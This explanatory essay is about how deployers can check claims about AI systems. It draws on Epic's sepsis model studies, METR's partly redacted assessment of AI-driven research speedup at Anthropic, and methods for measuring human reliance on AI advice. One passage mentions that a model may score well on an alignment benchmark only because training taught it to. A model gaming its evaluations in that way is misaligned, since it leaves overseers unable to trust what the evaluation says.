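Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that health systems commonly introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

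Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

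Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. This matters because the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a score looks accurate in the records but gives the doctor no new information. A hospital that read only the range on the fact sheet would not have learned how Epic defined sepsis, which alerts it counted, or that the model used antibiotics as an input.

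Results also varied widely between hospitals. Outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, totaling 922,754 cases, and found an average of 0.65 with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. An index that high means that almost all of the variation between results came from real differences rather than chance, so a hospital could have learned little about the model's performance on its own patients from even an accurate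 average.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, who also led the 2021 study, tested it with colleagues on 227,091 hospital visits. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on another 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

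| Version | Who tested it | Where | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Michigan researchers, 2021 | One health system | 0.63 |
| First | Three outside studies, combined | Several health systems | 0.65 |
| First | Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
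| Second | Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals in one group | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

The second version was better than the first at every site, and this time the outside results supported the vendor's figures. But those figures were hard to obtain. For Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

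Even when a model's AUROC is good, ward staff need to know much more about it. When Wong and colleagues set the alerts to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Epic also advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Following this advice at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest meant catching only about 42% of all cases.

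For more than five months, Dutta and colleagues had the model score every patient without showing clinicians the scores. This avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their study, where the model was already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so an alert could look correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

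TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's reply to the meta-analysis. A spokesperson said the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and that its call for local testing matches Epic's advice to customers. The first point is fair for the new version, but by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

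### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Hospitals could test Epic's claims because they had the patient records. The public has no comparable data for testing claims about what is happening inside an AI company, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

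METR sent a team into Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

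METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

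The main evidence that remains public is Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can dispute these choices but cannot check the redacted reasons for settling on a figure near two.

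*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the assessor, METR, also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can judge little beyond the assessor itself, and these disclosures help them do that.

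A second document shows how a true statement can mislead when it omits the uncertainty. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

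The contracts firm could easily face the same problem. Suppose the developer advertises an error rate "below 1%", and its private estimate is 0.83% with an upper bound of 1.5%. The claim is accurate, but a firm whose threshold for checking is 1% also needs to know the upper bound. It should ask for the number of errors and tests so it can calculate the bound itself.

### What to infer from silence

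Suppose four companies sell contract assistants with date error rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4.5%. Each company knows its own rate, but buyers know the four rates but not which company has which. If buyers assume that a silent company has the average rate of 2%, the two best companies gain by publishing their results. The remaining two then average 3.25%, so the company at 2% gains by publishing too. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can conclude that its rate is 4.5%. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981.

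This is the strongest argument for treating withheld evidence as bad news, but it assumes that the companies know their own error rates, can prove them cheaply and have no other reason to keep quiet. It also assumes that buyers notice when something is missing. If a developer has never tested its assistant on scanned leases, its silence about them reflects ignorance rather than a bad result.

Bayes' rule allows for innocent silence:

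odds that the system is bad, given silence = prior odds × P(silence if bad) / P(silence if good)

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant's error rate is above the threshold, and expects 90% of developers with bad assistants to withhold their results. If only 30% of developers with good assistants would withhold theirs, the firm should raise its estimate from 20% to 43% when a developer shares nothing. If 80% of developers with good assistants would withhold theirs, perhaps because their lawyers routinely forbid sharing test results, the firm should raise its estimate only to 22%.

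The firm should therefore consider what a developer with good results would have done. Counts of wrong dates are easy to share and help competitors very little, so refusing to show these counts to a serious customer is a bad sign. Refusing to hand over training data is a much weaker sign, since developers of both good and bad products have reasons to protect it.

Even when a developer has an innocent reason for not sharing evidence, the missing evidence limits how much reliance is warranted. Suppose the developer found ten errors in 2,000 tests on contracts like the firm's but cannot share the results, and the firm's own trial found no errors in 20. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.85% from the developer's tests and 13.3% from the firm's trial. Only the developer would have good grounds for not checking every date.

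Anthropic's redactions are harder to interpret than a missing error count. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks would be useful to competitors whether they indicated fast or slow acceleration, so Anthropic had a reason to remove them in both cases. The ratio in the formula is therefore close to one, and the redactions are weak evidence of whether the hidden material indicates fast or slow acceleration.

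Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it was allowed to make only part of its argument publicly and that a stronger case exists. This may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. It is safer to infer that the redacted evidence did not move METR's estimate far from the 1.9 on the public index. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion rests partly on the judgement of Cotra's colleagues, because METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration were redacted.

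### Reasons for withholding evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

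The security argument applies to evaluators as well. In a security update, METR (2026) describes two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Sharing secrets is risky even when the recipient is trustworthy, because every outside body that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target.

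Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold records than to withhold results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each of the four health systems analysed its own patients' data and shared only the results. Firms could test a contract assistant similarly, with each running an agreed test on its own contracts and reporting the numbers of dates and errors and the types of contract, without sharing the contracts.

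Commercial secrecy also justifies withholding less than companies sometimes suggest. A developer can keep its training methods secret and still tell customers how often the product fails on their kind of work. The argument for secrecy is stronger in Anthropic's case because the assessment is about how its research works, so the evidence is difficult to describe without revealing the secret.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to leaving such matters to private judgement. Accounting has settled methods, so an auditor can check the books in private and most people will know what the auditor's approval means. The study of whether humans could lose control of AI has no such methods. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.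 Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if outsiders cannot see the evidence. This argument is persuasive for disputed questions of that kind, but it matters much less for payment dates, where everyone agrees on what counts as an error.

A developer may be justified in keeping evidence secret, but the relying party still lacks that evidence and should be more cautious. The developer can bear some of the cost of that caution by guaranteeing its product. Suppose it promises to pay $400 of the $500 that each uncaught wrong date costs the firm. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile for the firm then rises from 1% to 5%. The promise would cost the developer about $2 per unchecked date at an error rate of 0.5% but $18 at 4.5%, so a developer that knew its product was bad would be reluctant to make the promise. However, the guarantee doesn't compensate a supplier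 who is paid late, and late payments may become more common if the firm stops checking.

### What each remedy lets the relying party check

| Remedy | What the relying party can check | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Whether the developer's tests resemble the target task | That the figures are correct and nothing important is missing |
| Outside assessors with deep access | The assessor's methods, interests and past verdicts | The evidence that the assessor saw but could not publish |
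| Local validation | The error rate on its own cases | Security, training data and failures too rare to appear in the test |
| Incident sharing | Whether other deployers have seen a particular failure | That others notice failures and report them |
| Legal duties | Whether the required documents and procedures exist | That somebody with the power to do so verifies their content |

Documentation is the easiest of these to provide, and it gives the relying party a basis for questions. *Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, describes interviews in which pathologists wanted to know how many cases an AI system had learned from, of what types and from how many sources. They compared this to knowing where a colleague had trained. A contracts team could similarly ask how many leases, amendments and scans the developer used. A scored summary, such as the maturity model from Sandia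 and Los Alamos, can organise the answers. But the first Epic model also had documentation, and only an outside test showed how far the figures were from what clinicians needed.

An outside assessor is most useful when the relying party could not run the test itself. Its approval of a company is stronger evidence if it has also published criticism of that company while depending on it for access. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, framing and questions of Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

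Local validation provides the strongest evidence for a task like date extraction. The firm can copy the silent test at Mass General Brigham. For a month or two, the contracts team enters dates by hand while the assistant extracts them in the background, so its errors don't affect suppliers. Someone then checks the clause wherever the two dates differ, and in a random sample of cases where they agree, since both could have made the same mistake.

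Before a silent test of the clause flags, the firm's lawyers need to write down what counts as a risky clause, because the result depends on that definition. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients using three established definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. If the lawyers wait until after the test, they may choose the definition that makes the assistant look best, or argue about every flag.

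Sharing incident reports helps customers detect rare failures. Suppose the assistant misreads one contract in 2,000 because of an unusual way of numbering amendments. A firm that signs 400 contracts a year has only an 18% chance of encountering the error that year, and if it does, it will probably dismiss it as bad luck. Fifty such firms would together encounter it about ten times, which is enough to reveal a pattern. They would also need to report how many contracts they had processed, since ten failures in 20,000 contracts and ten in 500 call for different responses. The developer should not treat a lack of reports as proof that the product works, because customers may not notice or report its errors.

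Regular contact makes such reports more likely. Browne and colleagues describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, another hospital system for detecting sepsis, met monthly with emergency department leaders. After a month of use, the team presented feedback to a governance committee and changed several working procedures. For the contract assistant, a smaller version would be enough, such as a monthly call in which the firm describes the errors it found and the developer says which ones other customers have seen.

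### Legal duties to share evidence

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these exchanges for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers, which the act calls providers, must give deployers instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Developers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

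Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system in operation. If a serious incident occurs, they must inform the provider and the authorities. Through these reports, the developer learns about local failures that it can fix but might not otherwise see. Deployers of many systems that help make decisions about individuals must also tell those individuals about the system's use.

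The act applies in stages, and the European Commission has proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Deployers should therefore confirm which duties are in force before relying on them. American states have tried similar rules. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers summaries of the training data and known limitations, and deployers to notify consumers. Legislators later delayed it.

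A tool that reads commercial contracts probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, which cover areas such as hiring, credit and some medical devices. The firm would then have to write equivalent duties into its purchase agreement. The most useful terms would require the developer to report the number of errors and tests for each type of contract, let the firm run its own silent test, and promptly notify the firm when another customer finds a serious fault. In return, the developer could ask for regular counts of the errors the firm's team corrects. A firm has far more bargaining power before it signs than afterwards.

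### What practitioners and affected people count as trust

The same evidence would not meet everyone's needs. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven "decision subjects", the study's term for affected people. The participants came from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Both groups associated trust with being vulnerable and expecting a good result, much as Lee and See do, and added that the task must be complex enough for trust to matter. The practitioners also distinguished trust from trustworthiness and from behaviour such as reliance and compliance.

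The interviewees' trust in AI depended more on the other people involved than on the features of the system. For example, a patient may accept an AI-assisted diagnosis because they trust the doctor. The importance of transparency, knowledge of AI and the chance to interact with the system varied between groups. Vereschak et al. recruited partly through colleagues and friends, and 14 interviews can't show how common these views are. But the importance of relationships fits what the developers of Sepsis Watch reported about working with hospital staff.

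In one study that Vereschak and colleagues review, people who worked on AI considered responsible-AI values less important, on average, than the general public did. People may also need different things from an explanation. A user may want to know whether a recommendation will save money, while the person it affects may want to know whether it is biased against people like them. In another study, people subject to financial decisions trusted AI too much because they saw it as a higher authority.

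Publishing the contract assistant's error rate would do little for suppliers. A supplier cannot check the assistant's output before the firm acts on it, and usually cannot choose another customer as easily as a patient might choose another doctor. It would gain more from seeing the payment date the firm has recorded and the name of someone who can correct it. The supplier knows when it expects to be paid, so it could catch errors that the contracts team missed, and the firm could pass those corrections on to the developer.

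## Measuring whether users rely appropriately

A silent test shows how often the assistant is wrong, but not what the contracts team does with a wrong answer. To find that out, the firm has to observe people using the assistant on cases with known answers. For the clause flags, the firm's lawyers would first label a set of clauses as risky or harmless. Reviewers would then judge the same clauses with the assistant's help.

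### Showing the advice at once or after a first answer

In a concurrent study, the reviewer sees the clause and the assistant's answer together and makes one decision. In a sequential study, the reviewer decides alone, then sees the assistant's answer and may revise the decision. Psychologists call the sequential design a judge-advisor system, because they developed it to study how people take advice from each other. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential design and four used the concurrent one, including two that used both.

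The concurrent protocol is closer to ordinary work, where the flag is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the contract. But a single decision can't show whether the advice had any effect. If the assistant and the reviewer both call a risky clause harmless, the reviewer may have followed the assistant or made the same mistake independently. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, consider this the main problem with earlier research, which counted every such case as over-reliance.

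A control group partly solves the problem. If other reviewers judge the same clauses without the assistant, the firm can compare the two groups' accuracy, including on clauses the assistant got wrong. This comparison shows the average effect of the advice, but not which decisions it changed.

The sequential protocol records each change of mind, but it also changes how people work. People who must answer before seeing the AI's flag have to read the clause, which they might otherwise only skim. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who decided first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. The reanalysis found that those who decided first followed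 the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. A sequential study could therefore make the contracts team's overall level of reliance look closer to ideal than it will be in daily use.

The AI's earlier advice can also influence users' first answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. One version of the AI suggested dengue far too often. Over the 60 cases with that version, participants increasingly chose dengue even before they saw the advice. The firm can check for this by comparing the first answers of reviewers who have used the assistant for some time with those of colleagues who have never used it.

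If the firm can run both protocols, it should use the sequential one to learn where advice changes users' minds, and the concurrent one with a control group to measure the effect of advice under normal conditions.

### What questionnaires measure

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is much easier than measuring their behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. But the answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. The ratings' correlation with how often people used the AI's explanations was only 0.26.

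Behaviour can also change while reported trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with an AI's help. Participants who saw explanations switched to correct advice in 39% of cases where they had first been wrong, compared with 30% for those who saw none. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

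The four items in that trust scale had a high Cronbach's alpha (0.89), which means that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. But agreement between items doesn't show that a score predicts what people do, or even that it measures trust. To validate a questionnaire, researchers also check whether the answers group together as the theory predicts and whether scores differ between situations that should produce different levels of trust.

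The most popular trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general, has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12. But Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust were separate factors, so this average can hide large differences. Suppose one reviewer averages 6 out of 7 on trust and 5 on distrust, and another averages 4.75 and 3.25. Both get a combined score of 4.75, although the first has strong mixed feelings and the second is mildly positive. The firm should report the two scores separately.

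Researchers also often reword questionnaires, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, and note that few researchers then check whether the new version still works. The US Army's trouble with confusing questions shows that new questionnaires need testing too.

Questionnaires can still help the firm find out why reviewers ignore correct flags, for instance whether they distrust the assistant or just find it slow.

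### Three ways to count the same decisions

Suppose the reviewers judge 200 clauses as risky or harmless in a sequential study. Their first answers are right on 120 clauses, or 60%, and the assistant is right on 160, or 80%. After seeing the assistant's answers, the reviewers are right on 153, or 76.5%. The table sorts the clauses into the eight possible patterns and labels each pattern under the three views of reliance that Raees and Papangelis found in the literature.

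| First answer | Assistant | Final answer | Clauses | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
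| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
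| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, which leaves out the first answer. The assistant was wrong on 40 clauses, and the reviewers ended up with its wrong answer on 32 of them, so over-reliance is 80%. They rejected 15 of its 160 right answers, so under-reliance is about 9%.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten experiments used it. It counts only the clauses where the first answer differed from the assistant's and one of the two was right. It has two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

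RAIR = switched to the right answer / (first wrong, AI right) = 45/60 = 0.75

RSR = kept the right answer / (first right, AI wrong) = 8/20 = 0.40

On this view, over-reliance is 1 − RSR, or 60%. The difference from 80% comes entirely from the 20 clauses where both the reviewers and the assistant were wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

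If the firm wants to know how often bad advice led reviewers to abandon a right answer, it should use 60%. If it wants to know how often the assistant's mistakes get past reviewers, it should use 80%, because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the assistant gives no protection against them. RSR also doesn't capture the harm done when the assistant agrees with a reviewer's mistake, after which the reviewer may become more confident and stop checking.

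A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis gives a third figure, an over-reliance of 15%, by dividing the 12 right answers that reviewers gave up by all 80 initial disagreements. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check each study's denominator.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, introduced the dominance view, which concerns how far an AI sways people's decisions, for better or worse. Only two of the 22 experiments used it. It compares odds across all N cases, here 200:

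automation bias = [12/(200 − 12)] / [8/(200 − 8)] = 1.53

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [15/(200 − 15)] / [45/(200 − 45)] = 0.28

An automation bias above 1 means that reviewers whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice more often than they kept their answer. An aversion below 1 means that reviewers accepted corrections more often than they refused them. The labels are easy to misread, since "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to a right one, which most people wouldn't call over-reliance.

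Some of the same researchers have since criticised RAIR and RSR. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rates have wider margins of error because they use only part of the data. This is true, but the odds ratios hardly help. The 200s nearly cancel out, leaving 12/8, or 1.5, so the measure of automation bias depends on the same 20 clauses as RSR.

Several simpler measures are also common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines three of them:

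| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the assistant's / all clauses | 177/200 = 88.5% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the assistant's answer / initial disagreements | 57/80 = 71% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers in those cases / initial disagreements | 53/80 = 66% |

Agreement and switching measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate, because they count following good advice and following bad advice the same way. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far someone moved toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. A reviewer who scores a clause's risk at 40, sees the assistant's 80 and moves to 70 has a weight of 0.75. This measure also doesn't show whether the new answer was better.

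Accuracy after disagreement depends on who was right, but it combines two kinds of success: accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people got no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The combined score would therefore be of little use to a firm worried mainly about bad advice.

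### Why always following the assistant would score better

If the reviewers had adopted all the assistant's answers, they would have been right on 160 clauses instead of 153. But their RSR would have been zero, and their over-reliance, as traditionally counted, would have been 100%.

This happens because the assistant wins most disagreements. Both parties were right on 50% of the clauses, only the assistant on 30%, and only the reviewers on 10%. When nobody abandons an answer that both parties gave,

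final accuracy = 0.50 + 0.30 × RAIR + 0.10 × RSR

so a rise in RAIR is worth three times as much as an equal rise in RSR. By always following the assistant, the reviewers would gain the 15 right answers they refused and lose the eight they defended. With a RAIR of 0.75, they would need an RSR above 0.75 to beat the assistant working alone.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The reviewers' reliance does not meet this standard. But Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always follow whichever party is better on average. A low RSR is therefore a poor reason to tell reviewers to reject the AI's advice more often. If they did so without getting better at spotting its errors, three out of four of the extra rejections would be mistakes.

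There is little sign that these reviewers can spot errors. When they disagreed with the assistant, they switched to its answer in 75% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. With so few clauses, that gap could easily be due to chance.

This analysis treats every error as equally bad. The reviewers' resistance was worthwhile despite the lower accuracy if an error they prevented would have cost more than about 1.9 times (15/8) as much as one they caused. That is quite possible for clause flags, because missing an unlimited liability can cost far more than reading a harmless clause twice. The firm should therefore count missed risks and false alarms separately before deciding whether its reviewers are too stubborn or too compliant.

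### Finding enough errors to measure

The RSR of 0.40 comes from only 20 clauses. The exact 95% interval for eight successes out of 20 is about 0.19 to 0.64, so the reviewers might keep a correct answer anywhere from one time in five to almost two times in three. RAIR, with 60 clauses, has an interval of about 0.62 to 0.85.

To measure RSR to within ten percentage points, the firm would need about 92 clauses where the reviewer's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. At the rate in the example, it would have to test about 920 clauses to find them. If the assistant gets 0.5% of payment dates wrong, the firm would have to test more than 18,000 dates, even if reviewers always read the contract correctly themselves. These figures assume that decisions are independent, so the firm would need a larger sample if a few reviewers made most of the decisions.

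Researchers get around this by choosing cases so that the AI is wrong unusually often. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified. This gave them many more chances to observe over-reliance. It also meant that a participant who always followed the AI would be right only half the time, instead of the usual 86%.

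This makes the results harder to interpret. Participants who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, and Schemmer and colleagues describe the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or give them feedback after the two practice reviews, but anyone who sensed that half the advice was bad had good reason to be wary of it.

A firm that plants errors can partly correct for them by putting the measured RAIR and RSR into the accuracy formula along with the proportions from real work. By this formula, reviewers who behaved like that group would be right on about 66% of the firm's clauses, far fewer than the reviewers in the example, despite having a much higher RSR.

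The correction assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way whether errors are rare or common. That is doubtful because people tend to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The firm could test this by giving one group a set with 10% errors and another a set with 40%.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Von Felten and colleagues trained one version of their AI on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases, and another mostly on dengue cases, which is an example of class imbalance. On the same test set, the first version was 82% accurate and the second 73%, but each participant saw 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each version.

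| Training data | Accuracy participants saw | Average RAIR | Average RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mostly dengue | 50% | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The same people therefore rejected far more correct advice when the AI's errors leaned towards one disease. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the AI. Another possible reason is that the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so participants may have rejected a dengue diagnosis even when the AI was right. In that case, they were using the base rate they had been told, which the selection of cases had made misleading.

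Because the number of errors stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show how people respond when errors become more frequent. It does show that RAIR and RSR are not fixed traits of a person or a system. The firm should plant the assistant's own past mistakes, in roughly the mix that occurs in real work. If it invents errors, such as a flag on the page numbers, reviewers may catch them easily, which would inflate their RSR. The firm should also use old contracts so that a planted error can't reach a supplier.

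### Separating poor discrimination from the wrong level of reliance

RAIR and RSR score decisions by their outcomes, but a reviewer can have good reasons for following advice that proves wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. For each clause, this decision-maker chooses between the reviewer's first answer and the assistant's.

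They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone takes the AI's answer, which is 57/80 for the reviewers, or 71%. People over-rely if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is below. The measure then uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the same party, whichever is better. Here it is the assistant's 80%.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
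- The constrained benchmark is the best score anyone could get at the reviewers' actual reliance level.
- The actual score is 76.5%.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the assistant too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the assistant on the wrong clauses. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare different tasks.

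The benchmark is difficult to estimate because no two clauses are identical. An upper estimate is the number of clauses that at least one party got right, which assumes the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. That gives 180 clauses, or 90%. A lower estimate comes from sorting the cases into groups and following the better party in each group. Suppose 50 of the disagreements concern standard contracts, where the assistant is right 48 times, and 30 concern heavily negotiated ones, where it is right only 12 times. Following the assistant only on the standard contracts gives 166 right answers in total, or 83%.

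| | Upper estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 83% |
| Ideal reliance level | 75% | 62.5% |
| Reviewers' reliance level | 71% | 71% |
| Constrained benchmark | 88.5% | 82.3% |
| Actual score | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Reliance loss, in points | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Discrimination loss, in points | 12 | 5.8 |

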